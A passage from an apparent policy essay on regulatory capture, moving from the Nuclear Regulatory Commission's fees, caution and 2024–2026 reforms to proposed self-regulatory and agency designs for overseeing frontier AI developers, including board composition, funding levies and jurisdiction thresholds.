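The NRC also depends on the industry for money. Under the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), fees have to cover about $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget, or 84%. Most of that comes from annual charges on license holders, and the rest from charges for particular reviews and inspections.

The law requires companies to pay the NRC's fees and Congress sets its budget, so a company cannot punish a strict regulator by refusing to pay. That makes the NRC less vulnerable to industry pressure than the Food and Drug Administration, which negotiates its fees with drug companies every five years and reports to them on how it spends the money, according to the AI Now Institute. But if many nuclear plants closed, the NRC would have to raise fees for the others, shrink or ask taxpayers for more, which gives its staff a reason to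 want the industry to survive.

Fees can also encourage caution. The NRC bills for reactor reviews by the hour, at a standard rate of $337 in 2026. If the total is not capped, the agency loses no money when a review takes longer, and a small company with no reactor to sell yet may struggle to pay for the extra time. The 2026 fee rule weakens that incentive by capping the charges for reviews that lead to a final safety evaluation.

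### Whether the NRC has been too cautious

In his May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC, President Trump criticized the agency's caution by comparing reactors authorized before and after 1978. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 civilian reactors that companies later completed. Of the reactors the NRC had authorized since then, only two had entered commercial operation by the time of the order, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

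Approval can be slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted its first design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. The company says preparing the application cost more than $500 million. When members of the public contested a license, the hearings often also took years.

But slow licensing explains only part of the lack of new reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen large reactors at eight sites, and companies finished only the two at Vogtle. Licensing those two took about four years. Building them took more than a decade, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. NuScale's first project collapsed ten months after the NRC certified its design, because too few utilities signed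 up to buy the power.

Applicants cause some of the delays. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the startup Oklo because the company had not provided enough safety information. Utilities had begun canceling reactors in the 1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became more expensive.

None of this clears the NRC completely. After Three Mile Island, it imposed new requirements on plants that already had permits and were under construction, which raised their costs. The prospect of a long review may also have discouraged companies from applying, and there is no record of the projects they would have proposed. The count of completed reactors therefore can't measure the full effect of the NRC's caution.

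The two complaints can both be partly true. An official who approves a reactor that later fails will get the blame, while hardly anyone notices a reactor that is never built, which encourages caution with new designs. But closing an operating plant causes an immediate and visible loss, and the agency's staff already know and trust its owner. These pressures would favor established operators over newcomers even if no operator had asked for that, although many of the same utilities also wanted new reactors.

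### Reforms since 2024

Congress and the president have since pushed the NRC toward faster approval. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, told the agency to rewrite its mission so that it would regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The mission statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 still puts public safety first, but adds that the agency works by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. The act also lowered the hourly rate the NRC charges companies developing advanced reactors.

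The executive order went further, calling for final decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12, with fee caps to enforce the deadlines. It also set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2026 the NRC adopted the caps but left the deadlines to a later rule. At the same time, it expected to have the equivalent of about 121 fewer full-time staff working directly on its main tasks, mostly because of resignations.

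In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The law protected commissioners from dismissal without cause, and Hanson said the President had given none. A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* made that protection almost certainly unenforceable. The NRC still had a quorum after Hanson's dismissal, but the remaining members had seen that they might lose their jobs if they opposed the President's nuclear policy.

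By late 2026 the NRC was changing almost every part of its licensing process. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that the agency published that summer. An October rule lets companies rely on safety approvals that the Departments of Energy and War already gave to demonstration reactors. The NRC still has to evaluate each commercial project, but it will start from the work of departments that want the reactors built.

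Another October rule sets target dates for contested hearings, about a year for most cases and six months for the simplest. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that hearings will begin while the staff are still reviewing the application, not afterward. This seems a sensible way to save time because it changes the order of the work and not the safety standard. But opponents may have to argue their case before seeing the staff's full analysis.

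A November rule is harder to judge. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes how it narrows the work of the NRC's independent safety committee to new technologies and other matters important to safety. In the 1960s, the same committee was the first to warn that a melting core might break through the containment building. The danger came largely from making familiar reactors bigger, not from a novel design. A committee that focuses on new technologies could miss a similar problem unless it or the NRC recognizes the problem as an emerging safety issue.

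These changes do not necessarily mean that industry has captured the NRC. If the public interest is what Congress writes into law, as Carpenter suggested, the ADVANCE Act changed the standard, and an agency that gives more weight to building reactors is following it. That defense is weaker where the executive order goes beyond the act. In particular, a national growth target gives the NRC's leaders some of the responsibility for promoting nuclear power that Congress separated from regulation in 1974.

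### One industry or many

In the early 1990s, the legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued that Congress decides much of an agency's future when it chooses how many industries the agency will regulate. An agency that regulates one industry hears mainly from one lobby, and its own importance depends on that industry doing well. Regulating several industries exposes an agency to lobbies that oppose each other and lets it survive the decline of any one industry. Rachel Barkow made a similar argument in *Insulating Agencies* (2010), which looked for protections against capture other than limits on dismissal.

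A regulator that specializes in one industry can know it better. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants and employs people who understand reactors in detail. A general safety agency would probably have few such people, so it would have to accept more of what a company told it. But expertise does not guarantee that staff will notice a problem, as Davis-Besse showed. And the people who know an industry best usually trained in it, have friends in it, or hope to work there later.

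Rival lobbies help prevent capture only when they disagree about the decision at hand. The Interstate Commerce Commission began by regulating railroads and took on trucking in 1935. The two industries competed for freight, yet the commission kept new truckers out, which suited the established companies in both. Rivals also have their own interests, so a coal company might welcome an unnecessarily strict rule for reactors.

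A broad agency can neglect its smaller duties too. An AEC study found the agency's safeguards for bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate". One explanation, the Senate committee reported, was that this work had not received the same attention as reactor safety. Congress responded by giving safeguards a separate office within the NRC.

Specialized and broad agencies can't be compared cleanly, because industries that get their own regulator tend to be unusually large, dangerous or politically powerful. Any difference in performance could come from the industry rather than the type of agency. The NRC's history supports, at most, the conclusion that a specialized agency needs some source of information and criticism outside the industry it regulates.

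### Overlapping jurisdiction as insurance

One such source is a second regulator. In 1969 Minnesota ordered a nuclear plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3% of what the AEC allowed. Federal courts later ruled that only the AEC could set such limits, but by then the AEC had already proposed cutting its own limits sharply. Minnesota's order may not have been the main cause, since two prominent scientists had also attacked the old limits. But the order made it harder for the AEC to argue that stricter limits were impractical.

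Suppose two agencies can each stop the release of an AI model, and each has an independent 30% chance of being captured. A developer can then get a dangerous model past them only if it has captured both, a 9% chance, compared with 30% for a single agency. But a developer that wants to block a rival needs to capture only one, and there is a 51% chance that at least one is captured. Overlap therefore protects against corrosive capture but makes entry-barrier capture easier. If stopping a release required both agencies to agree, the two probabilities would switch.

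These figures depend on the agencies being independent. If the same president can dismiss the leaders of both, one White House decision may determine what both agencies do, and the probabilities return to about 30%. A state or a court adds more protection because the president doesn't appoint its officials or can't dismiss them. Each agency may also do less work because it expects the other to catch any problem.

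A second reviewing agency adds delay and conflict. Two thirty-day reviews take sixty days if one agency waits for the other, and the agencies can demand incompatible tests. If each honest agency wrongly objected to one safe model in ten, and their mistakes were independent, the developer of a safe model would face at least one wrong objection 19% of the time. Agencies can save time by sharing test results, but then a mistake in the shared evidence will mislead them both.

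Overlapping jurisdiction works badly if companies can choose which regulator to obey. Before the financial crisis, some lenders could change their federal regulator by switching charters, and Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The office depended on fees from the firms it supervised, so it had reason to attract them. If an AI law gives several agencies authority over a developer, it should make the developer answer to all of them.

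### Which AI companies a regulator would cover

An AI regulator needs a legal definition of the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute points out that Walmart would be an AI company if the definition included every company that develops AI for its own use. A definition that broad would cover many competing industries, but it would spread the regulator's staff across thousands of uses that other agencies already regulate, such as AI in medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

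Most proposals for frontier AI instead use a threshold, the simplest being the amount of computation used in training. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests starting at 10^26 operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceeded in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models pose systemic risk above a tenth of that amount. Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training is finished, and applying the threshold does not require agreement about what the model can do.

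But computation measures the size of the training run, not the danger of the resulting model. As training methods improve, developers can produce equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss some very capable models. It could also cover a large model with few dangerous abilities.

A company's revenue or spending is easier to check than its training compute because it appears in the company's accounts. A revenue threshold also spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it can miss a well-funded startup that trains a dangerous model before it has sold anything. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses both compute and revenue. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

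A capability threshold would cover models that can, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. This threshold comes closest to what the public cares about. But the regulator would have to test a model to find out whether it had jurisdiction, and developers hold most of the evidence. A developer might also avoid looking for abilities that would bring its model under the law.

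The regulator could combine these measures, using computation or spending to decide which developers must submit models for testing, and the test results to decide what those developers must do next. The models it missed would then usually come from small training runs at companies with little money. There may be more of these as methods improve, so the regulator would also need the power to bring a particular developer under its jurisdiction on evidence of danger.

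### Who may move the line

The threshold determines who pays for compliance, so companies will lobby over it. Established developers could support a low threshold that burdens startups or a high one that exempts their own smaller models. If the regulator is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that the industry funds, the threshold may also determine who votes on the rules. Thomas would therefore let the supervising government agency change the threshold and have the private body only advise.

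The European Commission can change the AI Act's computation threshold itself. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. California's approach makes it harder for companies to win a quiet exemption from an agency, but a legislature may take years to act.

If a commission controlled the threshold and deadlocked over changing it, the existing threshold would stay in force. Because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, the law would then exempt increasingly capable models each year without a vote. Congress could reverse this default by having the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless a majority of the commission voted to stop it. The law might then gradually reach small companies that posed little danger, so the schedule would need a minimum threshold or an exemption based on spending.

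Thomas also wants the supervisor to be able to designate individual companies that have structured themselves to avoid the rules. A power like this seems necessary, but a president could use it to single out a developer for political reasons. Requiring published evidence and quick court review would limit that abuse while still letting the supervisor reach companies that evade the rules.

The statute should grant this authority clearly, whoever holds it, because courts no longer defer to agencies on unclear laws. The AI Now Institute therefore recommends that Congress expressly empower a new AI agency to interpret the terms that define its jurisdiction. Otherwise a developer could challenge each change to the threshold, and a court might decide which models the agency oversees.

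### Promotion, safety and where to house the regulator

Some proposals would have an AI regulator both regulate and promote the industry, as the AEC did. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues for a specialized body that would protect the public interest and promote innovation in AI. The second aim is understandable, because a regulator that ignored the benefits of AI could delay useful products for little gain in safety.

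A regulator can take those benefits into account without being responsible for the industry's growth. When it considers a test that would delay a model by a month, it should count what users would lose in that month. But if officials also have to meet a target for the number of models released or for the country's share of the world market, every adverse finding counts against them. The AEC kept its cooling tests quiet under that kind of pressure. A separate agency could pursue the target and argue openly against a safety rule it considered too costly.

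The Brookings proposal would also cover digital platforms such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. That would formally broaden the agency's jurisdiction, but many of the same companies lead in AI services, as the article observes. The agency would therefore hear from fewer rival lobbies than Macey's argument requires. Publishers, insurers and businesses that use AI might provide more useful opposition if the law gave them a way to take part.

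The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates frontier models, and Thomas considers it the best foundation for a regulator. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards but does not regulate. The main objection is that Commerce exists largely to help American business. The department can also be heavy-handed. Thomas recounts how it used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, before informal negotiations ended the restrictions.

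Thomas would split CAISI, moving its model testing and its coordination with other agencies into a new supervisor, separate from the standards institute but still in the Commerce Department. Thomas argues that any supervisor will follow the party in power wherever it sits, since presidents can now dismiss the leaders of supposedly independent agencies. That is right about major decisions, but the AEC's experience suggests that a parent organization's priorities also affect budgets and daily choices that no president notices. The AEC separated its regulators from its promoters internally, and a decade later Congress still thought they needed to be in separate organizations.

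The Treasury has reportedly proposed an AI body that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has long supervised private regulators, including the one for stockbrokers on which the proposal is based. But it lacks staff who can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and it lacks the security clearances to examine the evidence. Regulating many kinds of company may not protect the SEC from an AI lobby, because banks and brokers have little reason to oppose AI developers over a biological weapons test. AI could also receive as little attention at the SEC as bomb-grade material did at the Atomic Energy Commission.

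A new agency would have a single purpose and no existing loyalties. It would also be the hardest option to get through Congress, and it could take years to hire staff, during which developers would release several generations of models. It would be the option most narrowly tied to one industry, with few companies to oversee and few places to hire from besides those companies.

Moving CAISI's testers into a new safety agency might avoid the worst of these problems. The agency would start with people who already know how to test models, just as the NRC started with people who knew reactors, and Commerce would keep the job of promoting American AI. But staff bring their habits with them, as happened in the NRC's early years. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the agency its own research budget and an outside safety committee that could choose what to examine, and by leaving states some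 power to act when the agency does not.

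## Industry seats, public seats and funding: the self-regulatory model proposed for AI

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency. Several of the 2026 proposals for an AI regulator follow this model. An SRO could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and the president would not appoint its board. But the companies it regulates would choose some of the board's members and provide much of its funding.

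### How brokers regulate themselves

The usual template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA works. Every brokerage firm must belong to it, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA examines and investigates firms, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

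The SEC has final authority over FINRA's rules. Major changes go through public comment and often take a few months to get approved. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The default for minor changes therefore favors action, because they stay in effect if the SEC does nothing.

FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, and public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. In July 2026 Thomas counted twelve public governors and ten from industry. If all 22 vote and the industry governors vote as a bloc, they need two public governors to pass a measure but only one to block it with an 11–11 tie. A public majority of two is therefore a stronger safeguard against the industry writing its own rules than against it blocking new ones.

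After a scandal in 1994, the SEC required FINRA's predecessor to have a more diverse board, which gained more public seats. Dealers on the Nasdaq market had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects more recent complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favoring the firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none. The consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, but SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may benefit from such findings.

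These complaints describe corrosive capture, but they don't show that a government agency would have been stricter with the same firms. According to Thomas, the SEC has compared the SRO model with the alternatives and consistently concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in this conclusion, since without FINRA it would have to do the work itself.

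### How the power industry sets reliability standards

FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, while an AI regulator might have a dozen. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, may be a closer match for the technical work. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety, could develop into a similar body.

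FERC supervises NERC and can order it to propose a standard on a specific matter, but cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. The SEC has more power over FINRA because it can itself add to or delete from FINRA's rules.

NERC's procedures show how an SRO can stall. Its trustees are independent of the industry, but a new standard normally goes first to a ballot of power companies and other interested groups, where it needs two-thirds support, weighted by sector. In 2010 FERC objected that a failed ballot could prevent NERC from complying with its orders. NERC then gave its trustees a way to comply even when the ballot failed. An AI body that let developers vote directly on each safety test would need a similar procedure for failed votes.

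### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google did not give a ratio. The FARO would set safety standards and verify that developers followed them before releasing a model.

Until those standards existed, developers would hire auditors to check once a year whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the developer could respond to their findings before they finished the report. The report would then go confidentially to the FARO. Confidentiality keeps trade secrets and security flaws private, and may make companies more candid. But the developer would write the framework, choose the auditor and pay for the audit,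 and outsiders could not check the result. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is also helping to define which problems count as AI problems.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body in a shorter plan published in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but Hassabis doesn't specify how many seats, if any, the frontier companies would hold. The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with those companies, and later build its own secret tests so that developers could not tune their models to pass. Review would be voluntary at first and become a condition of release in the United States once the tests had proved reliable.

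The body might even coordinate a slowdown among developers. That would require legal protection, since competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the central legal limit on private governance of AI.

According to Kahn, Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called his plan thoughtful, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Stigler's theory predicts that companies will support such a plan if they expect to shape the rules, but they might also support it because they sincerely want predictable rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making the reviews compulsory. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the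 power to block releases from its first day.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like AI regulator under the SEC. The report cited unnamed people who said that Wall Street and Silicon Valley would both help set the safety standards (reprinted in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Banks want to limit AI's cybersecurity risks, so on that subject they might lobby against AI developers, who otherwise face no opposing lobby.

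| Proposal | Board | Money | Supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Independent directors and industry representatives | Industry | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency |
| Hassabis | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Federal government, with no agency named |
| Treasury-backed plan | Unclear | Unclear | SEC |
| Thomas | Elected industry governors and an independent majority | Levy on computing providers | New supervisor within Commerce |

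### What became of them by December

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said the new body should ideally start work "before year-end". By early December the administration had not created one. It had circulated a draft executive order for an AI SRO over the summer, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

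In mid-September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On September 25 he ruled out Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as his AI czar (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). The job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the divided task force that took over the question for 120 days. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, suggested that several existing agencies might each regulate part of AI. Meanwhile, officials relied on outside audits and on reports to company boards, which they believed would carry serious consequences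 under securities law.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment follows from a voluntary accord signed in September. It is closer to the auditing half of Google's plan than to FINRA.

A president could go further without Congress. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and exempt them from antitrust liability. Developers could then form a provisional SRO, and federal agencies could buy AI only from those that followed its standards. Compulsory membership and binding rules would still need a statute.

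### Who would sit on the board

Thomas's July design is the most detailed of the four. In April, Thomas proposed a board seat for every member company. With a dozen companies and an independent majority, that board would have needed at least 25 people. In the July version, developers elect a smaller number of industry governors, so no company is guaranteed a seat it could use to push for rules that favor it over its rivals.

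Thomas does not say how the companies would vote. If each had one vote, several smaller developers could outvote the largest, but if votes were proportional to size, two or three companies could control every industry seat. FINRA avoids both problems by reserving some seats each for small, mid-size and large firms. AI companies are also not fully independent of one another. Google and Amazon, for instance, have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

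The independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. The choice matters because it decides whether the board has an even number of seats. Suppose the industry governors always vote together and a measure needs a majority of all the seats. Each independent governor has an illustrative 10% chance of siding with them in one case and 30% in another.

| Board | Independents needed to force | Independents needed to block | Forcing and blocking at 10% | Forcing and blocking at 30% |
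| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 industry, 7 independent | 2 | 1 | 15.0% and 52.2% | 67.1% and 91.8% |
| 5 industry, 8 independent | 2 | 2 | 18.7% and 18.7% | 74.5% and 74.5% |
| 4 industry, 9 independent | 3 | 3 | 5.3% and 5.3% | 53.7% and 53.7% |

At 10%, adding an eighth independent governor reduces the chance of blocking from 52% to 19%, because the board can no longer tie when everyone votes. The chance of forcing rises slightly, because there is one more governor the industry might win over. Also giving one industry seat to an independent cuts both chances to about 5%. At 30%, the industry gets its way more than half the time on every board in the table.

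Competing developers would often disagree, so the table overstates the danger for rules that hurt some of them more than others. The table is more realistic for a rule they all dislike, such as one requiring an expensive safety test. A narrow majority of independent governors then protects the public only if nearly all of them stay independent.

### Who would choose the independent governors

Under Thomas's design, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates. A candidate would then need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the winner. This process could not select the first independent governors, so Congress would have to name them or create a special committee to choose them.

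Requiring both groups to approve independent governors should produce people whom developers respect, which would help when the board asks for something costly. But it also lets three of the five industry governors reject any candidate who seems likely to be strict. Over several rounds of appointments, the independent seats could fill with people the industry is comfortable with, even if nobody is corrupted.

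The same rule could stall the board. Suppose it has five industry and seven independent governors, whose five-year terms expire at an even rate. The companies could refill their own seats by election while the industry governors rejected every independent candidate. In just over two years, three independent seats would be empty, and the industry governors would outnumber the independents five to four. If measures needed only a majority of the governors in office, the industry would control the board. If they still needed seven votes, the industry could not pass rules alone but could block any it disliked.

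If Congress let independent governors stay until the board approved a successor, either group could keep an incumbent it liked by rejecting everyone else. A random draw from the committee's list after, say, 90 days might work better. As with the lottery in Michigan's redistricting rules, neither side could count on getting its preferred result by holding out.

Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Thomas sees this as the main protection from political swings, now that presidents can dismiss the leaders of almost any agency that might supervise an SRO. This arrangement protects the board's proposals more than the rules that take effect, because the supervisor would still have to approve every rule and the budget, and would hear appeals. A president who wanted weaker rules could have the supervisor reject strong ones.

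### When the board does not write a rule

Thomas expects that, without pressure, an SRO would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular topic by a legal deadline, as FERC can do with NERC. If the SRO did not respond adequately, the supervisor could impose its own rule, as the SEC can.

This backstop makes capture less likely to block a protective rule but more likely to produce one that serves the industry. Suppose the board and the supervisor each have an independent 30% chance of being captured. Without the backstop, both must approve a rule, so an industry-serving rule has a 9% chance of passing, but there is a 51% chance that at least one of them will block a protective rule. With an unlimited backstop, the supervisor can pass either kind of rule whatever the board does, so both chances become 30%, as with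 a single regulator.

Thomas would limit the backstop to keep the supervisor from taking over. The supervisor could act only on subjects listed in the statute, would have to take public comment on its requests and give reasons for its rules, and would face court review. These limits seem necessary, but each gives developers grounds to sue while the old rules stay in force.

The threat also has to be believable. A supervisor cannot write a good test for biological risks without people who understand them, and the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department center that Thomas would build on, resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn. If the supervisor were a commission such as the SEC, a tie or a lost quorum could also leave every proposed rule waiting for approval. Congress could let routine updates to tests take effect at once unless the supervisor objected, as FINRA's minor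 rules do.

Thomas is more optimistic about enforcement, because each rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one developer should want the SRO to enforce it against its rivals. That is plausible for a test that one company has already passed, but less so if every company has broken the same rule, because a complaint about a rival would invite scrutiny of the company that made it. The supervisor's direct enforcement power matters most in such cases.

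### Who pays

FINRA's members have to pay its fees, so none can threaten to withdraw funding. A voluntary AI body would lack that protection. If five companies each paid a fifth of the budget, any one could cause a funding crisis by leaving.

Thomas's April proposal would have charged AI developers. The July design would instead put a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Customers running foreign and open-weight models on American computers would then pay too, and the money would not come directly from a handful of developers. Congress would set a minimum rate, to keep the industry or a president from underfunding the body, and a maximum rate, to limit its growth.

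The levy could be small. Thomas assumes that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. Two hundred engineers would then cost $200 million a year, which a 0.1% levy on $200 billion of computing sales would cover. But the levy would not fully separate the payers from the regulated companies, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also build frontier models or invest in their developers. The minimum rate is probably the stronger protection, because it would prevent the payers from withholding money.

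Critics of FINRA say it has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. An AI statute could send fines to the Treasury instead, so that the SRO's staff would gain nothing from choosing profitable cases over important ones.

### Board drift and the credit-rating problem

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that an SRO could work, but doubt that a majority of public seats is enough. They describe "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. For example, an AI expert with no industry ties could join the board and later accept research funding from a developer, or start hoping to work for one. FINRA's definition of independence covers material business relationships, but it is harder to write a rule that covers a member's hopes of a future job.

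Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers, which pay agencies to rate their bonds and can hire a different agency next time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The comparison fits a compulsory SRO less well than it fits Google's plan and the December commitments, because a developer could not leave a compulsory SRO for a more lenient one but can switch auditors when it hires its own.

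The proposed remedy separates three jobs. AI companies would not fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested", but they could fund testing equipment shared by all evaluators. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. One suggested pairing combines RAND's experience of classified research with the civil-rights expertise of a nonprofit such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so they could not quietly withdraw either.

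This division makes it harder for a company to influence both the standard and the test. The proposal doesn't specify where the neutral money would come from. Congress can cut an appropriation, and some foundations hold shares in AI companies or depend on donors who do. A compulsory levy paid directly to the standard-setters might be a reasonable second best, even though the industry would ultimately pay it.

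### Whether the supervisor would take over

An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute argues that a self-regulatory organization tends to turn into a government regulator. When Congress gave stock exchanges the power to govern themselves in 1934, the SEC was meant to stay in the background. William Douglas, who later chaired it, said that the government would keep its shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after failures of self-regulation, Congress extended the SEC's power to approve, change and enforce the rules. FINRA still does much of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly determines how.

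The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving private parties coercive power without government control. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

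An AI SRO that blocked a model would face the same problem, since months off the market could cost a developer billions of dollars. Its order might have to wait for the supervisor's review. A slow review would defeat the order if the developer could release the model in the meantime, and would otherwise leave an unexamined order in force. The Cato essay sensibly recommends that Congress set deadlines for these reviews and decide whether a developer may release a model with interim safeguards.

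The essay also proposes several smaller bodies in place of one. A private evaluator for cybersecurity could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Each supervisor would know its subject, and no single body would control the whole industry. But a general-purpose model raises risks in all of these fields, so its developer would need several approvals. The evaluators would also compete for the same scarce experts. And one president could direct all the supervisors, so having several would give less protection than it appears to.

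To people who prefer an ordinary agency, Thomas replies that Congress could in theory let one pay market salaries, charge the industry fees and write rules quickly, but has never given a direct regulator all of these features, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs. This is a good reason to use an SRO for testing and technical standards, but a weaker reason to let one decide which companies may sell their models. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, likewise accepts SROs as one part of AI regulation but not as a substitute for the rest.

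The Washington Examiner article suggests making any compulsory regime expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would force lawmakers to look at the results. But deadlock in Congress would end compulsory oversight, so developers who dislike that oversight would have a reason to encourage deadlock. If Congress doesn't renew the regime, the body could instead keep its powers and lose something the companies value, such as its antitrust exemption.

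### The accounting-standards alternative

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects that all these designs end with an official the president can dismiss. Gadinis would copy the model used in accounting, where a private board writes the standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them.

In 1973 the accounting profession set up an international committee in London to write accounting standards, and ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognize the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no power over the standards,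 which more than 140 jurisdictions now require.

For AI, this structure would give neither the companies nor the president a say in the text of the standards. Changes could also stall at fewer points than in an SRO, because no supervisor would have to approve each one. But the London club reformed because the SEC could withhold something it wanted. AI companies would need a similar reason to accept strict standards, such as a law, an insurer's demand or a condition of government contracts, because the board's rules would not otherwise be binding.

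Accounting boards have also given way to political pressure. In the early 1990s the American board proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have lowered their reported profits. Technology companies objected, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal. The board then required companies only to disclose the cost of the options, and did not make them count it as an expense until a decade later. The companies had persuaded politicians to put pressure on an independent board, without anyone dismissing a member or cutting its budget, and AI developers could do the same.

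The auditors are another weakness. Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and replacing voluntary contributions to the American standard-setter with compulsory fees. An AI version would probably need both public inspection of auditors and compulsory funding from the start.

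### Moving between the regulator and the industry

Under any model Congress chose, the oversight body would hire from a small field in which the frontier companies are the main employers. Thomas would have company researchers work temporarily on the SRO's technical committees. This would keep the SRO's knowledge current but let the researchers help draft rules for their own employers. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators, so that they do not use the work mainly as a route to a job at a developer.

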